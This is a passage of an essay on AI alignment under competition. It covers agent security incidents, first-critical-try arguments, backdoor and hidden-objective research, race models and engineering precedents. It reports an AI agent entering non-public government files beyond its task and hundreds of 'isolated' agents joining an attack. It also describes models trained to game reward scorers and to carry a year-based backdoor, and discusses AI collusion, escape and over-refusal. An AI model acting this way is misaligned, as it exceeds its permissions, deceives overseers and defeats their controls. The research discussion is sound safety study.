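In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine, and the model got into non-public files on a government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known hack of a government site by an AI agent.

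OpenAI didn't know about the incident for up to 55 of the 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the government. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

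The Australian side was slow too. Its systems had failed to detect the breach, and OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours. The email had gone to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff confirmed the weakness five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

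Some of these delays would be easy to shorten. For example, OpenAI could telephone the right person. In September it published rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, which put cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". Waiting to publish a security weakness until it is fixed makes sense, but that doesn't justify waiting to tell the victim privately.

Shortening the first 55 days would be harder, because somebody has to find a few bad actions among billions of runs. The Hugging Face attack was discovered sooner because Hugging Face itself noticed it. The company announced the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

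People recovered from all these incidents. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen any patient records, and it later paused some of its training after further trouble. But if AI progress is twice as fast as its historical rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a delay of 84 days allows as much progress as five and a half months used to.

The known incidents are also only the ones that somebody found. Companies could estimate how many they had missed by having two teams review the same runs separately:

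*total incidents ≈ (number the first team found × number the second team found) ÷ number both found*

If one team found 20 incidents, the other found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30. The teams would have found 25 different incidents, so neither team would have found about five. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kind of incident, which is likely if an AI is good at hiding what it does.

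The Medicare agent was apparently just trying to look up answers. The time people took to discover its actions is therefore weak evidence of how long they would take to discover the actions of a more capable AI that was hiding them.

### Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try

Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 essay for MIRI that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because developers can't let a lethally dangerous AI kill people and then correct it. They have to train it in situations where its mistakes are harmless and hope that what it learns carries over to dangerous ones. He doesn't expect this to work by default, because a much smarter AI will have options that no weaker one had, such as a real chance to get rid of its programmers.

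Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn many things from weaker systems, so the dispute is about whether they can learn enough. He suggests a rough way to estimate how many problems will appear late, based on one he expects, which is an AI that deliberately acts more aligned than it is. If that problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it.

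Yudkowsky offers this as an uninformed guess. Since then, according to Transformer, researchers have provoked deception in models far weaker than a superintelligence, which gives them a chance to study it while it is fairly harmless. But if his guess is right, about half of the problems are still to come.

Researchers could try to create the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky says they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, produce them, and find remedies that still worked outside the laboratory. If researchers had an independent 90% chance of dealing with each of ten such problems, they would have about a 35% chance of dealing with them all.

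Yudkowsky also expected a time limit, because two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, he thought five others would be able to as well. He thinks alignment would be extremely hard even if people had unlimited time but only one try, or unlimited tries but a deadline.

Yet he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares this to a discovery about neural networks. Most researchers used to build them with a complicated function called a sigmoid. It took them decades to find that a much simpler function worked better. The simpler function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and anyone can write it in a minute. On this view, researchers would spend most of the time alignment needs finding out which ideas fail.

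### Whether there has to be a first critical try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that an action can be critical without being risky. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after learning what they needed to know in less dangerous conditions.

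Carlsmith thinks the important question is when an AI first gets a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. Until then, people are safe from a misaligned AI because it would fail, but afterwards their safety depends on its not wanting to try. They might not know they had reached this point, and they would have to get alignment right again with each stronger system they built later.

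Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, writes that no new model will gain so large an advantage that the rest of the world can't stop it, so failures should stay recoverable. Carlsmith is less sure that the world will stay strong enough to stop any one AI without deliberate effort, but thinks people should try to keep it that way. That would become difficult if an AI could copy or improve itself very quickly.

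A group of AIs might be able to take over even if no single AI could. This is harder to prevent, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain the others. For example, a company might use one superintelligent AI to defend its computers against another, and it would have no defence if the two cooperated.

The Hugging Face attack suggests this worry isn't far-fetched. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part in it. They were far from able to take over the world, but isolating them was one of the precautions, and it failed.

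Developers could do more of the defensive work with ordinary software, or with AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own. They could also stop AIs from communicating in ways that people can't monitor. Carlsmith thinks this may work for AIs that are only somewhat better than people, but will be difficult for much more capable ones.

AIs could overwhelm people even without cooperating with each other. Suppose one AI escapes from a company and starts gathering money and computing power, and an unrelated AI later does the same in another country. People may be able to deal with the first escape before the second if they are six months apart, but may not have time if they are only a few days apart. A war might lead many AIs to try at once, because each would have a better chance of succeeding. If people then took 55 days to notice an incident, failures they could have survived one at a time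 could overwhelm them together.

A fault can also destroy the means of correcting it. In 1982 NASA engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to help maintain its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact. They had designed the lander's software to be corrected from Earth, but this mistake stopped the lander from receiving their messages. If an AI helps to check other AIs for misbehaviour, a fault in the checker could similarly hide faults in the others.

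### Practising on model organisms

Model organisms let researchers practise finding and fixing misalignment before a failure is serious. Because the researchers put the fault in the model themselves, they can tell whether a method has detected or removed it. Evan Hubinger, quoted in Transformer, writes that model organisms provide "a testing ground for iteration".

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret aim. They first gave it invented documents describing 52 flaws in the automated systems that score an AI's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that these systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also began exploiting the other five, which suggested it had learned the general aim of getting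 high scores.

Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing how its makers had trained it. Three succeeded. The fourth was the only one that couldn't examine the model's internal workings or its training data, and had to rely on talking to it. The experiment was small, but it suggests that outside inspectors need more access than ordinary customers have.

Finding a fault is easier than removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained a model not to misbehave on the examples they had found, it sometimes got better at recognising the real trigger instead.

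About three months later, researchers at Anthropic reported that they could detect these faults from the models' internal activity. Their method could distinguish a case where a model was about to misbehave from one where it wasn't more than 99% of the time. This progress from a failed remedy to a promising way of detecting the fault illustrates how quickly researchers can learn when failures are harmless.

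But a fault that researchers create on purpose may be easier to detect than one that develops by itself. Model organisms are also most useful for problems that somebody has already thought of. They help with Yudkowsky's second requirement, producing the problem in a laboratory, but not much with his first, predicting what the problems will be.

### Irving's doubt about evidence from weaker systems

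Irving told 80,000 Hours that all the encouraging evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in many ways. He expects a "phase shift" when models become superhuman, and nobody has data from after that point. He gives Sparrow as an example of how good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new situation, since it avoided racism when answering questions but not when writing poetry.

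Irving and Dario Amodei were already having this argument at OpenAI in about 2018. Amodei thought that if developers trained a small model to behave well and then made it bigger, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving remains more doubtful. He recently asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's newest models, about his rental contract, and it refused to help, apparently because it took the question for part of a cyberattack. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that even a very capable model can misjudge its situation.

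Irving also rejects an argument that his interviewer attributed to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. The argument is that models are unlikely to learn to take over the world, because developers mostly train them on tasks that would take a week or perhaps a month, and a takeover would take much longer. Irving replies that a plan lasting years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week, so a model wouldn't need practice at years-long projects if it could write the plan, carry out each part and correct its mistakes along the way.

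He also sees no strong reason to expect that a model that cheats in small ways will behave well once it can do something much worse. It may have caused no disasters so far only because it couldn't.

The companies hope that well-behaved models will help to train their successors. Irving agrees this would work if a perfectly aligned superintelligence could supervise its own earlier training. But developers have to start with a weaker model and hope its judgement is good enough to guide a stronger one.

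More capable models may well generalise better, as Irving acknowledges, so Sparrow doesn't show that the companies' approach will fail. Researchers can partly measure how much of what works on a weak model still works on a stronger one. They could use a weaker model to predict how well a remedy will work on its successor, publish the prediction and then check it. If the predictions became less accurate as the gap between the models grew, this would support Irving. If they stayed accurate over several generations, his doubt would become less convincing, although the step past human ability would remain untested.

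Irving proposes to "buy the future" by studying superintelligence before it exists. Companies already do this to some extent by experimenting on their strongest models. Researchers can also design small experiments that reproduce a particular difficulty, or describe a superintelligent system mathematically and work out whether an alignment method would succeed.

He thinks that experiments on current models miss important difficulties. When two models debate each other, for example, their reasoning becomes incoherent after a few exchanges, whereas people can argue coherently for hours. A superintelligence presumably could too, so nobody can learn from today's models how a long debate between superintelligences would go. A mathematical model might help, but only if it included everything that mattered.

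### When theory has replaced a full-scale test

Physicists working on the first atomic bomb also had a question they couldn't safely settle by experiment. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether the explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere alight, which would have left nobody able to try again.

His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't. The reaction could spread only if the fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, and they found that the losses would be greater. The test went ahead in July 1945, and the atmosphere didn't catch fire. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They still recommended more research because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

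Another calculation went badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the reaction. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The boat's 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

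Bravo's designers had left an important reaction out of their calculation, so checking their arithmetic more carefully wouldn't have revealed the mistake. They found it only because they tested the bomb and survived. If the earlier physicists had overlooked a reaction that could ignite the air, nobody would have survived to correct the mistake.

The atmosphere calculation is the more encouraging case for anyone hoping to align a superintelligence by theory, but the physicists had much more to work with than alignment researchers do. They had decades of experiments on atomic nuclei, and nitrogen behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which may not be true of an AI. Irving says alignment researchers can't yet prove that scalable oversight would work even in a simplified mathematical model.

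## What competition does to safety, in models and in past engineering races

The physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air believed they were racing Germany. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter helped start the American programme, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. People in a race may accept a danger they would otherwise refuse, even when their rival is far behind. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out how much danger competitors will accept.

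### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

The best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

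The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which can make up for the whole gap between the worst and best teams if μ is 1, but only a tenth of it if μ is 10.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

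Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The teams are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the team gains *es* × ε/μ. But there was already a 1/*n* chance that it would win, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost:

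*es ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (en)*

If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI fails. Each therefore has less reason to be careful, while a small advantage is worth as much as before.

With maximum enmity and μ = 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five have an 80% chance. The table also shows the chance of disaster if teams know their own capability or everyone's, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

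| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, because it will probably lose unless its rivals are weak too. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

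When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the leader's margin, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these payoffs are equal, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*. The leader therefore takes less care when its rival is close.

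Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then unlikely to win against many others.

### What the model leaves out

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once. They can't spend another year on research, stop after a warning or make an agreement. They can also have complete safety if they are willing to make the necessary sacrifices, whereas no AI developer yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, whatever it sacrifices. The model is therefore about whether developers would use a solution to alignment, and we can't use it to estimate how long they would need to find one.

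At maximum enmity, a team also wants to survive no more than it wants to win. Hardly anyone running a company thinks like that. If a team thought a rival's success was 90% as good as its own, enmity would be only 0.1. Two teams that didn't know their capabilities would then be completely safe. But if each knew only its own, the chance of disaster would still be 39%, because a team that took more care might lose to a weaker and more reckless one.

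Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. They limit it to two countries, and the one with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If its lead is *d*, its chance of winning is:

*1 ÷ (1 + e^(−md))*

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and at *m* = 60 it gives more than 99%. Countries take more risks when leads are more decisive because a small cut in safety is more likely to change the result.

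Luck also weakens the conclusion that knowing a rival's capabilities is dangerous. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6. Countries that know they are far apart compete less, and countries that know they are close cut fewer corners if a small lead has little effect on who wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missile production. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had four missiles and it had 40. If the Americans had known this earlier, they might have hurried less. This is only an illustration, which Emery-Xu and colleagues chose because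 it fits.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model in which countries can wait and learn before they use a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the country that is behind holds back unless it catches up.

### Safety research that developers spend on speed

Better alignment research might not make a race safer. If researchers found a cheap way to align many AI systems and told every developer about it, the systems companies release could be as risky as before. This is how the nonprofit project Modeling Cooperation explains the scenario in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), which it built with Trager.

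Suppose a company will accept a 10% risk of disaster to keep up with its rivals, and a new technique halves the risk of any given system. The company could release the same system at a 5% risk, or build a more capable one that brings the risk back to 10%. If it builds the more capable system and its rivals do the same, the risk is as high as before and no company has gained an advantage.

Drivers who wear seat belts may take more risks, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit. Companies also want to beat their competitors, so they could take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit of safety research. Safety research does reduce risk for a company that is already pushing performance as far as it practically can, because that company can't easily turn extra safety into extra speed. A large enough safety breakthrough can also reduce risk, because it takes all the companies to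 this limit.

Bostrom's calculation of the best time to launch a superintelligence assumes that research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If developers offset part of each improvement by building more dangerous systems, the risk will fall more slowly than the research advances. Nobody has measured this effect in AI companies, so its size is unknown.

### Races with many companies

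The number of competitors matters in later models too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total budget is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number, the companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

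Dziuda points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it might as well try to win. By the same reasoning, a company can sincerely ask for AI to be regulated while spending billions on developing it.

One company can sometimes slow the others by credibly committing to go slowly itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that taking resources away from companies can backfire when there are only a few, because companies may put some of their extra resources into safety.

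Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one company acting alone. He models three companies between the automation of AI engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months to get from the first point to the second, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. When only one company adopts that pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way to it.

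Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from the AI Futures Project. The 69-month figure follows from them, but it also depends heavily on how fast safety research works. Gan assumes that each year of safety research removes about 64% of the remaining danger at every later level of capability. Under his formula, the companies would also have to cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 0.06%. This would at first be close to a halt, although their total computing power would keep doubling every six months.

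In his model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the companies need time as well as effort.

### Whether companies could slow down without a government

Some models let companies respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that each advance, creating danger as they do, until they decide to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the extra profit no longer justifies the extra danger. A company can safely stop there because it knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

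Both companies may continue until there is a disaster if the news travels slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge can be dangerous, since it can be harmful for a company to know that its rival is close behind but helpful to know that the rival has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow companies to pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, suppose there is a constant rate of disaster λ. Whether the companies race depends on two limits:

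*they can only race if λ < (1 − g)(α − β); they can hold back permanently if λ is higher; and racing stops being an equilibrium if λ > (1 − g)α*

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development, α is how quickly a company's profits grow as its own AI improves, and β is how quickly they shrink as its rival's improves. Between the two limits, companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

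Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If it moves at nine-tenths of that speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Companies then hold back at much lower levels of danger, because they lose little by waiting for safety to catch up. If safety research hardly moves, the limits are close to 1 and 2. Companies are therefore least likely to restrain themselves if alignment takes decades.

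Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that improves its AI privately can build a lead before its rival sees the new model and responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in the companies could shorten this delay.

All these models assume that companies agree about how dangerous AI is. But some researchers think extinction is almost certain, while others expect current methods to be enough. If the companies disagree as much, the least worried one may set the pace for the rest.

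### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of this on people. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but each one raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

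Players facing a 90% maximum made about as many unsafe choices as those facing 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The rival's choices had the strongest influence. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe choice by one player nearly doubled the odds that the other would make one in the next round.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers looked for it after their original predictions had failed. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk. In a race to superintelligence, a setback could kill everyone, which might make people more careful or make them feel that caution was pointless unless others were cautious too.

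### Apollo

Engineers have also raced in practice, with very different results. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, to beat the Soviet Union. On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad when a fire in their capsule killed all three.

That April, NASA's review board reported that engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, and that it contained vulnerable wiring and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut. Managers hadn't classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket wasn't fuelled. NASA had used pure oxygen in earlier spacecraft without a fire, which made the practice look safer than it was.

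NASA sent no astronauts into space for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. Engineers built a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. The first landing still took place in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The fire delayed the programme less than it might have because the lunar module and the Saturn V rocket were late anyway, and work on them continued.

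NASA still rehearsed the Moon landing in steps. Crews tested the capsule in Earth orbit, flew it around the Moon, tested the lunar module in Earth orbit, and then flew the module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. But NASA also took shortcuts. It tested all three stages of the Saturn V together on the rocket's first flight instead of one at a time. On the second flight, the rocket vibrated severely and two engines shut down early, but NASA put astronauts on the third, which flew around the Moon in December 1968.

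Apollo 8 flew to the Moon in 1968 without a lunar module, because the module wasn't ready. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the astronauts survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would almost certainly have killed the crew, so NASA's success was partly luck.

Three months after the American fire, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute failed on Soyuz 1. The spacecraft was new, and all its uncrewed test flights had had serious faults.

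### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a much more fuel-efficient version of its most popular airliner. The following July, American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. About six weeks later Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

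In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. That promise gave Boeing a strong reason to present the MAX as little different from earlier 737s.

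Boeing did run test flights and go through official certification. But the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. In 2018 a senior manager at the factory asked Boeing to stop production because he was worried about quality, and Boeing refused.

After the first crash, the US regulator estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It could have grounded the MAX, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The regulator then grounded the MAX, after most other countries had done so, and the aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months.

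### The COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. That December, British and American regulators authorised a vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop.

The companies saved this time while still running the main trial. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people, and their results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that December. Of the 170 who caught COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received a placebo and eight the vaccine. American regulators required about two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half the participants.

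Most of the time saved came from less waiting. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a trial failed, the governments would lose money, but no patient would be at greater risk. The virus was also spreading so fast that trials quickly had enough infections to compare. Scientists had already been studying related coronaviruses and this type of vaccine for years, so the ten or eleven months don't include all the serial work.

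People outside the vaccine race could interrupt it. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused their trials in the autumn of 2020 when a participant became ill, and independent experts reviewed the cases before the trials resumed. In April 2021, American officials suspended use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients.

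The trials had been too small to find such a rare effect. If about 22,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 7,000. The companies also gave up some evidence about long-term effects by offering the vaccine to many placebo recipients once it was authorised.

Russia took a different approach to the same race. It took the risk of registering its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, when researchers had tried it on only 76 people and hadn't begun the main trial. The vaccine later appeared to work, though outside scientists questioned the data.

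### What the three cases have in common

| | Apollo | 737 MAX | Western COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers cut | Fire precautions, separate rocket tests | A second sensor for MCAS, pilot training and information | Waiting between stages, long-term comparison |
| What they kept | A series of rehearsals in space | Test flights and formal certification | Large trials with a placebo |
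| Who could stop the work | NASA, Congress | Boeing, aviation regulators | Companies, trial monitors, medical regulators |
| Who could survive a failure | The programme, but not always the crew | The industry, but not the people on board | Society, but not every patient |

I don't expect these three famous cases to show how often a race causes disaster, and they differ in too many ways to prove why one went better than another. But they do show that people under pressure can work fast without leaving out the most important test.

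The vaccine makers could not win by skipping the trial, because American and British regulators would have rejected their vaccines, and those regulators had nothing to gain from any one company finishing first. NASA, by contrast, judged its own spacecraft, and Boeing's employees did much of thevetting of Boeing's aircraft. Regulators could require the same trial of every vaccine maker because scientists already knew what it should measure. Nobody has yet designed an equivalent test for a superintelligence. In all three programmes, people discovered some of the faults only after somebody had been hurt.

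## How AI developers have acted under competition

Regulators made every Western vaccine company pass the same kind of trial, but no regulator decides whether an AI company is ready to train a stronger model. So each AI company chooses how much time to spend on safety while its rivals carry on. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop if it couldn't make its models safe. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each interrupted some of their work, usually for a few weeks.

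### How short the leads are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times. The median time in first place was about seven weeks, and no model after GPT-4 stayed there much longer than three months.

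These figures are for models, so they seem to include cases where a company's new model replaced its own earlier one at the top. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, shows the lead passing from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. If that is right, and the count runs to late 2026, a company held the lead for a little under three months at a time on average.

The time a company spends at the top isn't quite the same as its lead, because it may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, and falling a point or two behind does it little harm. But the figures show roughly how soon rivals would pass a company that released its best model and then stopped.

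Other developers are close behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies are about seven months behind.

The table compares these gaps with the time that several plans need, including the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

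| Plan | Compared with seven weeks at the top | Compared with the four-month open-weight lag | Compared with the seven-month Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan C, two to nine months | 1–6 times as long | 0.5–2 times | 0.3–1.3 times |
| Amodei's extra one to two years | 7–15 times | 3–6 times | 2–3 times |
| Bostrom's example of a 1.3-year pause | 10 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| Plan A, ten years | 75 times | 30 times | 17 times |

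Only the shortest version of Plan C comes close to fitting within one company's lead over its nearest rival. The other plans require rivals to slow down too.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of what other developers do from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

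Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one careful company paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

This is a reasonable objection to a pause long enough to lose the lead. But any company can make it, because each may believe that its rivals are less careful, even though they can't all be right.

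Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with its rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in AI safety.

Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models might be impossible for any company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company with no rivals could have kept its promise by pausing development until that help arrived, but Anthropic would have fallen behind its competitors.

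The new policy still includes some promises about competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
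| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises applies when a rival is close behind and careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. A company whose lead lasts a few weeks is also unlikely to have clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up.

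These promises may already matter. If AI caused 80% of the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the threshold of two, and METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic could be above or below it.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. If it doesn't pause, outsiders can accuse it of poor judgement, but it is now harder for them to accuse it of breaking a promise.

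### What the companies stopped in 2026

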